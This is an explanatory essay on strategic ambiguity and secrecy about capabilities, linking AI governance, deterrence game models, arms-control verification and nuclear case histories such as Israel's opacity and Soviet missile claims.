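# Strategic ambiguity about AI capabilities, and what secrecy does to trust in AI oversight

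## What is strategic ambiguity, and how does it differ from secrecy?

Strategic ambiguity is the practice of deliberately leaving others unsure about one's capabilities, intentions or rules in order to influence what they do. Diplomats and nuclear strategists popularized the phrase. It now also describes part of how governments and companies handle artificial intelligence (AI). Outsiders often cannot tell what the most capable AI systems can do. Secrecy is the broader practice of intentionally withholding information, whether or not others know there is something to find out.

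Israel has never officially said whether it has nuclear weapons, so its neighbours have to plan without an answer. The United States says openly that it has them but keeps its warhead designs secret. This secrecy prevents rivals from obtaining designs they could use. Israel's refusal to say matters because it leaves others in doubt, and it would matter even if there were no designs to steal.

Deception aims to create a false belief. A general who parks inflatable tanks in a field wants the enemy to mistake them for real ones, whereas a government that declines to comment leaves the enemy to form its own estimate. The two can overlap, because a refusal to comment, combined with a few hints, can lead a rival to overestimate what the government has. Uncertainty need not be deliberate, because sometimes nobody knows what a system can do, not even its owner. Opacity means that outsiders cannot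 see how a system works or what it can do, whatever the cause. They can seldom tell from opacity alone whether it results from strategy, legal caution, or the owner's own lack of knowledge.

### Capability, intention and threshold

Ambiguity about capability leaves others unsure what a state or developer can do. In the nuclear case, they do not know whether the weapon exists or would work. In AI, the equivalent question might be how reliably a model finds exploitable flaws in software. Ambiguity about intention leaves others unsure whether a known capability would be used. American policy on Taiwan is the usual example. US naval power is well known, but successive administrations have avoided a binding promise to defend the island with it. This kind of ambiguity does not require a secret. If a president has not decided what to do, he has no decision to hide, but the other side is as unsure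 as if he had decided and concealed it.

Ambiguity about where a rule begins to apply affects the people subject to it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14409 has US agencies set, through a classified process, the level of cyber capability at which an AI model becomes a "covered frontier model" and falls within a voluntary review before release. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the review would reach only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). That gives a developer a rough idea of the threshold, but not enough to know whether its next model crosses it. This ambiguity may or may not be deliberate. An unpublished threshold can make companies careful well short of it, but it also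 leaves them unable to show that an official set it in the wrong place or moved it.

### Deep and shallow secrets

Secrets also differ in how much outsiders know about their own ignorance. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele defines a secret as information that one party intentionally conceals from another. In 1988 she distinguished shallow secrets from deep ones in private disputes, and *Deep Secrecy*, by the legal scholar David Pozen (2010), extended the distinction to governments. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, but not what anyone said there, the secret is shallow. If she doesn't know about the meeting and has no reason to suspect one, the secret is deep.

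Pozen objects that a government secret has no single target. Some officials know the content, others know only that a secret exists, and most citizens may know nothing, so the same secret can be deep for some people and shallow for others. He therefore treats depth as a matter of degree, with four measures: how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it. He imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only people at the agency and a few in the White House know of it, the secret is about as deep as possible. If several Justice Department lawyers learn that some such plan exists, the number of people who know barely changes, but the plot may not survive, because the lawyers' job is to enforce the law, which forbids assassination. If a newspaper reports that Washington is considering covert action against an unnamed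 foreign leader, thousands of outsiders can begin to guess the target and the method.

Pozen concedes that this scheme is awkward, because a secret's depth depends on how broadly one describes it. For example, a developer may train an AI model, and even use it internally, without announcing it. Everyone who follows the industry knows that developers train models before releasing them, so it is no deep secret that such undisclosed models exist. But outsiders may have no reason to suspect that a developer has a particular model that is skilled at breaking into computer networks. Pozen offers no general solution, but suggests asking what notice people have had and what they could reasonably expect.

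The distinction matters for accountability because citizens can't request a document, sue for it or vote against the people withholding it unless they at least suspect that it exists. The political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, on whom Pozen draws, conclude that citizens have a chance to challenge the keepers of a shallow secret but are at the mercy of those who keep a deep one. Unredacted's *what is deep secrecy* (2010) applies this to the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on requests for government records, noting that people can hardly request a record they have never heard of.

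Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), a US agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists whenever the fact of its existence or non-existence is itself classified. This "neither confirm nor deny" response has to cover both cases, because if agencies gave it only when a record existed, it would amount to a yes. The requester is left with an unusual kind of shallow secret. She knows that the agency is withholding an answer, and she can appeal, but the record she is seeking may not exist.

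A chance to contest a secret doesn't guarantee much either. Pozen notes that a secret can be shallow and still thoroughly opaque. The *New York Times* complained that closed committees in Congress gave lobbyists too much influence, but it could do so only because everyone knew that the committees met. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon examines shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal government conduct, a problem she thinks scholars have not acknowledged enough.

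Strategic ambiguity can influence its target audience only if the secret is shallow for them, meaning that they at least suspect the capability exists. A weapon can't deter an attacker who has never imagined it. The same weapon may remain a deep secret to everyone else.

### The audiences of official silence

A government that declines to say what its AI systems can do withholds that information from rival states, the companies it regulates and its own citizens. Rivals may become more cautious, or may fear the worst and speed up their own programmes. Companies have to guess what officials will object to, which leaves officials room to decide case by case. Citizens lose some of the evidence they would use to judge the policy and its effects. Pozen argues that citizens often have a better claim to an answer than the foreigners the state is acting against, because the government acts in the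 citizens' name and with their money.

Officials usually justify silence by pointing to foreign rivals, but silence can keep information mainly from the public at home. In 1946 US Army codebreakers read the first of several thousand Soviet intelligence messages, in a project known as VENONA. The messages identified spies inside the American government. According to *Secrecy*, the historical appendix to the 1997 report of a US commission, Moscow learned of the project early on through a spy in the codebreaking agency. The American public heard nothing until the 1980s, and apparently nobody told President Truman. Meanwhile Americans argued bitterly about the extent of Soviet espionage with very little reliable evidence. The two historians quoted in the appendix do not think the silence was irrational. With a war on in Korea, they write, military leaders almost certainly thought any codebreaking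 advantage too valuable to give up, even one that Moscow knew about. Still, Moscow's knowledge of the project reduced what the secret protected without reducing the harm at home.

### Secrecy as state control

That appendix came from the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* (1997) treats secrecy as a form of government regulation that governs what citizens may know, rather than what they may do. Officials can shape what people are able to argue about and object to without censoring anyone, by deciding which facts reach them.

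*Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (Moynihan, 1997) compares secrecy with ordinary regulation. In the early 1930s, federal agencies issued rules with the force of law that the public often could not obtain. Congress responded with the Federal Register Act of 1935, which provided for the publication of such rules, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which imposed procedures on the agencies that make them. Congress did not reform secrecy in the same way. Anyone can look up a pollution limit and object to it, but when the regulation is a secret, Moynihan told the Senate, "the citizen does not even know that he or she is being regulated". According to the commission, no statute outside parts of the nuclear field said what officials could classify, and secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret". In the mid-1990s, some 5,300 officials could classify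 information on their own judgment. About two million more officials and a million people in private industry could classify it by applying earlier decisions. Together they produced nearly 400,000 new designations at the highest level alone in 1995.

Moynihan's remark is too strong, because it describes only deep secrets. When a secret is shallow, citizens know that officials are withholding something but cannot judge whether they have good reason. The comparison with regulation still holds in one important respect for an unpublished AI threshold or test result, because the people affected by a decision cannot examine the grounds for it.

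The commission accepted that a government must keep some secrets, including the identity of informants, some intercepted signals and information that could help terrorists. It claimed that officials would protect these secrets better if they classified less overall, and it proposed a statute requiring officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure against the need for protection. But its vice chairman, Representative Larry Combest, wrote in *Protecting National Security Secrets in a "Culture of Openness"* that the commission's two goals, protecting secrecy and reducing it, were "divergent at best" and in some respects in conflict. A similar problem in AI is the transparency-security trade-off, in which information that proves an actor complies with a rule may also help a rival attack that actor or catch up with it.

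American classification still rests largely on presidential orders. Executive Order 13526, which no later order appears to have replaced, sets three levels. Information is Confidential if officials can reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. In each case the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or administrative error, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. Officials must also not classify information when they significantly doubt the need, much as the commission had proposed, but this rule gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. Information can be classified only if the government owns or controls it, or produced or commissioned it. An AI company's own test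 results therefore do not become classified merely because they are alarming, and a company that withholds them does so for its own reasons.

### Safety claims and trust

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers and governments use capability evaluations to test what such a model can do, especially in dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biology. A tester might record how often the model succeeds in breaking into a practice network. Government bodies that test frontier models include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Showing that a model has an ability is easier than showing that it lacks one, since a failure may only mean that the testers used poor methods.

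A developer or government may use such tests to support a safety claim, which is a statement that it knows a system's risks and that those risks are acceptably low. Verification means checking a claim with evidence that the claimant cannot simply make up.

People may believe a safety claim without verification, so trust needs to be distinguished from trustworthiness. People trust an agency or company when they rely on it to do what it says. It is trustworthy if it is honest and competent enough to deserve that reliance. A careful laboratory that publishes nothing may deserve trust but receive very little, while a careless one with good publicity may be widely trusted. A fall in public trust is therefore not a harm in itself if the institution did not deserve that trust. Secrecy does more serious harm by depriving people of the evidence they need to judge how much to trust an institution.

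### When ambiguity counts as deliberate

Silence is not always strategic, so ambiguity counts as deliberate here only if it meets three conditions. Documents must show that a person or organization chose to withhold information. That person or organization must have had an audience in mind, either named or reasonably inferred. It must also have passed over an available alternative, such as publishing a summary.

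Requiring a documented choice helps avoid mistaking ignorance for strategy. A developer cannot withhold a result it does not have, and AI models sometimes surprise their own developers. A hard case is a developer that decides not to run a test because it would rather not know the answer. If it wrote that decision down, there is a documented choice, but the test result does not yet exist.

Ordinary confidentiality is the other rival explanation. Unlike strategic ambiguity, it doesn't depend on keeping an audience in doubt. A company that keeps its training methods from competitors, or an agency that shields an informant, wants to protect the information and would be just as happy if nobody thought about it. A classification stamp by itself shows only this wish to protect information, since under the US order officials must consider what damage disclosure would do, but not whether other people's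 doubt would be useful. Silence also reveals little about motive when there was no alternative, either because the law forbade disclosure or because any summary would have given away the protected information.

By this test, VENONA was a case of secrecy, with heavy consequences, rather than strategic ambiguity. The historians quoted in the commission's appendix call the decision to keep the messages secret "tacit", which suggests that nobody recorded a choice. Moscow also already knew, so it is hard to name an audience whose doubt anyone hoped to exploit.

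The test is more likely to miss deliberate ambiguity than to find it where there is none. Competent secret-keepers leave few documents, and outsiders may not find them for decades, so some deliberate ambiguity will look like confidentiality. If a case fails the test, that means only that nobody has yet shown the ambiguity to be deliberate.

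## When does a state gain by hiding what it can do?

Hiding its strength can help a state win a war, but it can also cause a war the state wanted to avoid. The standard explanation comes from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so Fearon asks why two rational governments don't agree on a settlement that reflects their strength instead of fighting. Suppose they are disputing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the odds are even, war is worth $30 to each, and both should prefer any split that gives each side more than $30. But if each is sure it would win, both expect war to be worth $80, and no split of $100 can give them both that much.

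Fearon argues that rational leaders can disagree like this only if each knows something the other doesn't, such as the quality of its troops or what an ally will do. He calls this private information. Both sides could avoid a damaging mistake by sharing it, but each wants a better deal. A weak state may get better terms by exaggerating its strength, and a strong one may hide its strength so that the enemy doesn't prepare, so neither has much reason to believe what the other says. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary discounted Russian warnings before they arrived, writing that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". A government can be more persuasive if it does something that a weaker or less determined one would be unwilling to do, such as mobilizing its army, but this can raise the risk of war.

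Fearon's main example of hidden strength is Japan in 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought Russia would almost certainly win a war. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided Japan attacked at once. Japanese intelligence had a clear picture of the Russian forces in the region, while few foreigners understood how much the Japanese army had improved. Japan would have accepted a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia saw no need to offer one. The Japanese could not correct Russia's misjudgment of their army by announcing that it was good, since the Russians had no reason to believe them. Explaining how they planned to win might have convinced the Russians, but would also have made winning harder.

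*Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* models two states that start with no secrets from each other and choose how heavily to arm before they bargain. Across a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this uncertainty creates a risk of war.

### A small deterrence game

A simple game shows who benefits from this kind of doubt. A rival has to decide whether to attack a state that may have a weapon. The rival gains 4 by attacking an unarmed state, loses 6 by attacking an armed one and gets 0 by waiting. If it puts the chance of a weapon at *p*, an attack is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 4 − 10*p* on average, so it attacks only if *p* is below 0.4. An armed state can either prove that it has the weapon by showing it or stay silent, but an unarmed state can only stay silent.

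Suppose there are 100 such states, and the rival knows that 50 of them are armed but not which ones. If all of them stay silent, attacking any one of them has an average payoff of −1 for the rival, so it waits. The unarmed states are safe because the rival cannot tell them from the armed ones, and the armed states don't need to prove they are armed.

If only 30 are armed, the rival gains 1 on average by attacking a silent state, so it attacks. An armed state can prevent this by showing its weapon, because the rival then knows that it would lose 6. But once all 30 have done so, only unarmed states are still silent, and the rival is certain to gain 4 by attacking one. Economists call this unraveling.

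Unraveling can also start above the 40 percent line. If 17 of the 50 armed states show their weapons, 33 of the remaining 83 states are armed, which is just under 40 percent, and the rival now attacks the silent ones. The other armed states then have to reveal their weapons too. So when half the states are armed, two outcomes are stable. Either every state stays silent and is safe, or every armed state reveals its weapon because the rival would assume a silent state is unarmed.

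Armed states act differently when disclosure harms them. Suppose an armed state loses 5 if it is attacked and 1 if it shows its weapon, because the rival learns something about how the weapon works. It will show the weapon only if staying silent carries more than a 20 percent chance of attack. When half the states are armed and everyone expects the rival to wait, even a small loss from disclosure gives armed states a reason to stay silent, which protects the unarmed ones. When only 30 are armed, they still show their weapons, since they would certainly be attacked otherwise.

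Now suppose an armed state loses 6 by revealing its weapon, more than the 5 it loses when attacked. No armed state will reveal its weapon, and because only 30 states are armed, the rival attacks everyone. The rival loses 6 in each fight with an armed state. Both would avoid the fight if the armed state could prove its strength without losing much. Japan was in roughly this position in 1904.

### When the weak state can choose to arm

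The game above takes the number of armed states as given. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) lets the weak state choose whether to arm, and finds that inspections can then lead to more weapons.

In their model, a big power, A, faces a small power, B, that starts without advanced weapons. B can pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then decides whether to admit inspectors. The inspectors never make mistakes and cost very little, so the result does not depend on inspections being unreliable or expensive. Finally, A decides whether to attack. A can be one of three types. A dove would leave an unarmed B alone, and a hawk attacks whether or not B is armed. An opportunist, like the rival in the simple game, attacks if it knows B is unarmed but not if it knows a B with ordinary intentions is armed. B does not know which type it is facing.

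A also doesn't know whether B is "normal" or "crazy", the model's term for a state that might, for example, share its weapons with terrorists. The chance that B is crazy is small, but inspectors can't rule it out, because they can find a weapon but can't tell what its owner would do with it. Let *a* be A's gain from attacking an unarmed B, *c* the damage B's weapon would do to A in a war, and *d* the harm to A if it leaves the weapon in B's hands. Against an armed B, A gets *a* − *c* from attacking and −*d* from holding back, so it attacks when *a* is greater than *c* − *d*. If B is normal, *d* is smaller than *c*, and the weapon deters A when *a* is modest. If B is crazy, *d* is larger than *c*, and A would attack even if *a* were zero.

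This fear can stop the unraveling. The crazy type values its weapons more in peacetime, so it has more to gain from any disclosure that might prevent an attack. If B unexpectedly shows a weapon, A may therefore conclude that B is crazy, and attack. This gives armed states a reason to keep quiet even if disclosure would not harm them directly.

Baliga and Sjöström then compare full disclosure with full ambiguity. If A always finds out whether B is armed, opportunists attack whenever B is unarmed, so B always tries to arm. If A never finds out, A's doubt gives B some protection even without a weapon, so a normal B arms only some of the time when weapons are expensive enough.

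Normal states must still arm some of the time to sustain the doubt, because A would have little to fear if they never did. For a normal B to arm only some of the time, the chance of an attack has to equal the cost of the programme divided by the product of its chance of success and the weapon's value in a war. For example, if the programme costs 1, works half the time and produces a weapon worth 10 in a war, the chance of an attack has to be one in five. B would always arm if the chance were higher and never arm if it were lower. Ambiguity therefore reduces arming but does not remove the danger of war.

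Inspections do harm in this model because A cannot credibly promise to leave B alone if the inspectors find nothing. An opportunist would break that promise as soon as it learned that B was unarmed. By not inspecting, A in effect commits itself to sparing an unarmed B, so B has less reason to arm.

Hawks and doves never gain from inspections, because the findings would not change what they do. Some opportunists may want inspections if ambiguity doesn't reduce arming much. In one version of the model, A can send either a conciliatory message or a tough one that amounts to a demand for inspections. Only opportunists send the tough message, and B responds by arming, so the demand makes inspectors more likely to find weapons.

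The small power, B, does not always benefit from ambiguity either. An opportunist that is unsure whether B has the weapon may attack when B does have it, even though proof of the weapon would have deterred the attack. For some parameter values in the model, the big power is better off with ambiguity and B would prefer openness.

The argument applies only if B would want to arm rather than be known to be unarmed. If weapons are so expensive that B would go without them even when A could see this, A gains nothing by tolerating ambiguity, and the usual argument for inspections holds. The model also leaves out prestige, which a state can get only from weapons that others know about. Baliga and Sjöström, who mention Iraq under Saddam Hussein as a motivating case, prove that ambiguity can reduce arming but do not estimate how often it has.

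### Which capabilities are worth showing

How much a state loses by revealing a capability depends on the capability. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study capabilities that work only while they are secret, in rivalries that last for years without war. They argue that a state is more likely to signal such a capability if it could be duplicated, so that losing it would matter less, and if the rival would struggle to develop a countermeasure. A navy that can track submarines by their noise may lose little by revealing this if quieter submarines take many years to build. Revealing an unknown flaw in a rival's computer network is much riskier, because the rival may fix it within days.

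In the simple game, the rival attacks when the chance of a weapon is below its gain divided by the sum of its gain and its loss, which is 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4. If one state's demonstration lets the rival develop a countermeasure that cuts its loss from 6 to 1, this threshold rises to 0.8. The state that showed its weapon still deters an attack, but barely. Other states with the same weapon can now rely on silence only if the rival thinks at least 80 percent of silent states are armed.

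A state might try to avoid this by announcing a capability without showing it. An article in War on the Rocks points out that a rival will probably not believe a bare claim that someone can switch off its missiles or find its submarines. Fearon described this problem with statements that a state could make just as easily if they were false. A state can also reveal part of what it has. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) compares ways the United States did this with new weapons, including the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft.

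Green and Long write about long peacetime competition, while Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), ask when a state should reveal a secret weapon during a crisis. Working with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, they built a formal model of an aggressor and a defender that are unsure of each other's strength. They illustrate it with imagined crises over Taiwan and in the South China Sea. The study has no sample of past crises and gives no numerical results, so its conclusions depend on its assumptions, not on measurement.

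Jensen and colleagues find three situations in which revealing a new weapon makes sense. A much stronger state whose rival has underestimated it can reveal the weapon instead of making a more direct show of force. Between states of similar strength, a defender can reveal one to make a reckless rival more cautious. A state whose forces have performed badly in another war can use a new weapon to restore its reputation, and they expect Russia to do this more than the United States because of Russia's setbacks in Ukraine. In every case, the rival has to notice the weapon and understand what it means.

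This advice is hard to apply. The first two situations cover both unequal and evenly matched rivals, so a government could find a reason to reveal something in many crises. Which reason applies depends on what the rival's leaders believe and how much risk they will accept, which a government cannot learn from the model. Jensen and colleagues warn that a badly judged disclosure could cause escalation or give the rival time to prepare a countermeasure.

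### Why arms control is rare

Rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons and let each other check, even when arming is expensive and doubt is dangerous. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to a transparency-security trade-off, since the monitoring that an agreement needs may also show an enemy where the weapons are and how to destroy them. If a state would have to reveal more to prove compliance than it can safely reveal, the two sides can't reach an agreement, even when both would prefer one to an arms race. They find evidence of this among the great powers between the world wars, between the superpowers during the Cold War, and in Iraq after the Gulf War.

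In Baliga and Sjöström's model, inspections endanger B when they reveal that it has no weapons. Coe and Vaynman's argument also applies to a well-armed state that is keeping its promises, because inspectors who count its permitted weapons may learn how to attack them. Some monitoring reveals less, so how easily a state can comply in the open depends partly on what inspectors need to see.

### Deterring AI projects with the threat of sabotage

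In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply deterrence to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if one state built it, rivals would fear for their survival, because that state might dominate them or lose control of the AI. They therefore expect states to threaten to sabotage any project that comes too close to building it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

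The sabotage could escalate. A state might begin by spying on a rival's developers, then secretly corrupt their data or degrade a model's training. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

In the simple game, suspicion discouraged an attack because the suspected weapon was finished. Here it encourages one, because the suspected project is dangerous but unfinished. Suppose the rival gains 6 by disabling a dangerous project and loses 4 by hitting a harmless one. If *q* is the chance that the project is dangerous, sabotage is worth 10*q* − 4 on average, so the rival acts when *q* is above 0.4. Silence therefore protects a project only when suspicion is low. When *q* is above 0.4, the owners of harmless data centres have a reason to let inspectors in, unless inspection would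 harm them more than sabotage.

A state may face one adversary inclined to attack it if it is weak and another inclined to strike first if it is becoming strong. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models this situation. In the model, whether ambiguity is a stable choice depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is. Better spying can therefore make ambiguity unstable.

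The strategy Hendrycks and colleagues propose depends on accurate intelligence. If rivals cannot see a project, they cannot stop it in time, and if they cannot tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, they may attack a data centre that only runs consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on most AI companies would be easy, and they argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They also suggest that AI inspectors might one day confirm compliance without exposing a project's secrets. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that a state could probably not hide a race to superintelligence, because the project would need to be so large. But size mainly reveals that a project exists, and a rival could know where a data centre is without knowing what its owners are training there.

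The threat of sabotage also has to be visible to deter a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to carry out sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. Yet by Green and Long's argument, a state should keep many of the tools they list secret. A rival that learned of an unknown flaw in office software, for example, could fix it. Training runs can also fail for innocent reasons, so the victim may mistake an attack for a technical fault. Such an attack may delay a project, but it does not deter anyone from starting the next one.

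Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, doubts that states can deter the development of superintelligence. A state making a threat has to specify what will trigger it, and nobody can yet describe superintelligence well enough to define reliable signs that a rival is close. Development may not involve crossing one clear threshold, and a state that builds such a system may still fail to use it well in its armed forces. If governments believe that superintelligence would give them an enormous advantage, there may be no available threat strong enough to stop them. Private companies, which do much of the work, may also have different interests from the governments issuing or receiving the threats.

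She adds that opacity and secrecy make it hard for a state to advertise its own AI capabilities. She allows that credible threats to energy supplies, data centres and access to advanced chips might influence a rival. She thinks deterring particular uses of military AI is more feasible than deterring its development.

Researchers also disagree about verification. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. They say verification has worked in the past under these conditions. Lonergan emphasizes that AI is a general-purpose technology with both civilian and military uses. If the same buildings and chips serve both, inspectors will have to look more closely, and a state will have to reveal more to prove its innocence. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call for distinguishing dangerous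 projects from acceptable ones, which suggests that this problem is still unsolved.

### Demonstrating restraint

A state could instead try to change what rivals believe about its intentions. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. They accept that a lead large enough to do so is speculative, and that rivals might fear it enough to attack first. Showing restraint is meant to protect the United States from that attack, and they present it as an option to weigh against others rather than the best one.

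Fearon's problem applies here too, because an aggressive government would make the same promise. Patell and Guest look for signals that an insincere government would be reluctant to send, such as public commitments that would damage the country's reputation if it broke them. But they note that a penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a government that has gained overwhelming power, and that even sincere leaders may change their minds or leave office. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

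They therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to attack another country's survival in this way. Some of these steps depend on technology that does not exist, but others could be taken sooner, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide how AI models behave.

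The United States will find it hardest to demonstrate restraint when a rival is certain that it will gain a decisive advantage. But rivals may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is close to it, or that it would be permanent. The less certain they are, the less reassurance they need to decide that a preventive war isn't worth the risk. Some uncertainty about American capabilities may therefore make American promises easier to accept. A government that boasted of an approaching decisive lead would have to offer much stronger guarantees.

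## What did nuclear ambiguity achieve, and at what cost?

Israel, the Soviet Union, Iraq, the US Navy and South Africa all left others unsure about weapons of mass destruction, and historians now have documents or testimony from inside each case. The governments had different audiences in mind, and in several cases the ambiguity had its largest effect on someone other than the intended audience.

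### Israel

Since 1965 Israeli governments have pledged not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. The pledge forbids building them only if building counts as introducing. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, tried to settle the meaning while negotiating the sale of Phantom jets with Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. According to the minutes, published by Burr and Cohen (2014), Rabin said that in his personal view a state introduces nuclear weapons by testing one or officially acknowledging it. Warnke thought that having all the physical components was enough. Under Rabin's definition, Israel could keep a finished arsenal in storage without breaking its pledge. President Johnson told Warnke to stop pressing Israel, and in the letters that completed the sale each government reserved its own interpretation.

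By 1969 American officials believed that Israel had a nuclear bomb or was very close to having one. The Pentagon's leaders wanted President Nixon to press Israel to stop, if necessary by holding back the jets. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, warned that doing nothing would involve the United States in "a conspiracy with Israel". Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, supported some of their ideas but thought it might be enough if Israel kept its weapons secret. "Public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself," he wrote in a draft memo. Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage.

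On 26 September 1969 Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, alone. Nobody has found a record of their agreement in either country's archives. The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) infers from later documents that Meir promised Israel would not test or declare nuclear weapons, or make them visible. The White House then stopped pressing Israel and ended the secret annual visits by American experts to its reactor at Dimona.

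Israel's neighbours were probably not the main audience for its nuclear ambiguity. An Arabic report by Al Jazeera summarizes the Israeli researcher Yonatan Touval's argument that governments in the region, including Iran's, had long treated Israel as a nuclear power. He argues that the policy was meant to ease diplomatic pressure, and that it let Washington protect Israel's military advantage without defending it openly in the institutions that try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Kissinger's memo supports this reading, since he worried about what the public would know. Israel was mainly withholding an official statement that other governments would have had to answer.

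Defenders of the policy say it gave Israel deterrence without the usual political consequences. *Israel's nuclear amimut policy and its consequences* (*amimut* is Hebrew for opacity or ambiguity) claims that Israel deterred non-conventional attacks without announcing its capabilities, although deterrence theory says a state should announce them. Landau, Asculai and Stein (2013), in *Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity, Arms Control Policy, and Iran*, argue that Israel's low profile also had advantages for the wider region. *The Value of Nuclear Ambiguity in the Face of a Nuclear Iran*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, cites fifty years of regional history as proof.

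That history is weaker evidence than it looks. The arsenal did not prevent conventional war. Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, and Iranian missiles targeted the facilities at Dimona in 2026. Iraq had chemical weapons in 1991 and fired only conventional missiles at Israel, but American threats may also have deterred it. In any case, a declared arsenal might have deterred the same attacks. Ambiguity itself can be credited with avoiding a reaction, such as an Arab government deciding that it had to build a bomb too.

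Nuclear ambiguity has also weakened democratic control in Israel. In his book *The Worst-Kept Secret*, the Israeli historian Avner Cohen accepts that opacity has served the country's interests but argues that it has reduced accountability. His case, as the Arms Control Association's *Wrestling With Nuclear Opacity* explains it, is that American nuclear weapons go through annual budget reviews in Congress, periodic reviews of doctrine and Senate scrutiny of treaties, while Israel has nothing similar. INSS's *The Routinization of Nuclear Ambiguity* argues more narrowly that officials have let secrecy spread from facts about the weapons to questions about policy. Israelis could debate who should be able to authorize a nuclear strike, for example, without confirming that the country has nuclear weapons. Disclosing the facts brings severe punishment. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona,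 gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper in 1986 and served 18 years in prison, according to the Hindustan Times' *Israel hammers Iran's nuclear programme but won't admit its own*.

The bargain also kept American officials uninformed. The US ambassador to Israel asked for the record of the Nixon-Meir meeting and never got it. Kissinger wrote on the request that he had never seen such a record. In mid-1970 an official on the State Department's Israel desk was still trying to arrange another visit to Dimona. By 1975 the department was refusing to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although US intelligence was convinced.

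Some members of Congress have recently begun to object. In May 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, thirty House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking for information about Israel's nuclear weapons. In the letter, posted on Rep. Joaquin Castro's office website, they argued that Congress has a constitutional duty to understand the nuclear balance in a war that American troops are fighting. The Arms Control Association's *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons* (2026) calls this a rare challenge to the policy. In June, according to the Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva, Rubio told Congress that most of the world assumes Israel has nuclear weapons, but that the United States does not discuss them because Israel has never admitted having them.

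### The Soviet Union

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out intercontinental missiles in large numbers. This was deception, but it relied on secrecy. The Americans could not count the missiles, so they made projections. According to a declassified Defense Department history, a 1959 US estimate projected 35 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, told The Real News Network that in 1961 the CIA estimated about 120 missiles, the State Department about 160 and the Air Force many more.

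The Soviet Union had only a few launchers, usually counted as four at Plesetsk, besides those at its test range. These launchers were for the R-7, a missile that Khrushchev later called "only a symbolic counterthreat", according to the history blog Weapons and Warfare.

Some American analysts had doubted the estimates early. In April 1960 a group drawn from the armed services, the CIA and the codebreaking agency reported that it could find only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam. This contradicted the official figures but did not disprove them, since there might have been sites nobody had found. The agencies did not revise their figures until September 1961. The new estimate, which the Office of the Historian has published as *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, cites the first positive identification of missile bases and better evidence of how the Soviets deployed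 their missiles. It lowered the estimated number of launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still more than the Soviets had.

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that even after a surprise attack the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviets could hit by striking first. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), he recalls that the speech was meant for both Moscow, which was disputing Western access to Berlin, and the NATO allies. Washington also briefed the allies with pictures, expecting Soviet spies to hear of it. Two days later the Soviet defense minister told a party congress that the threat did not frighten the Soviets, but Khrushchev could no longer claim to be ahead.

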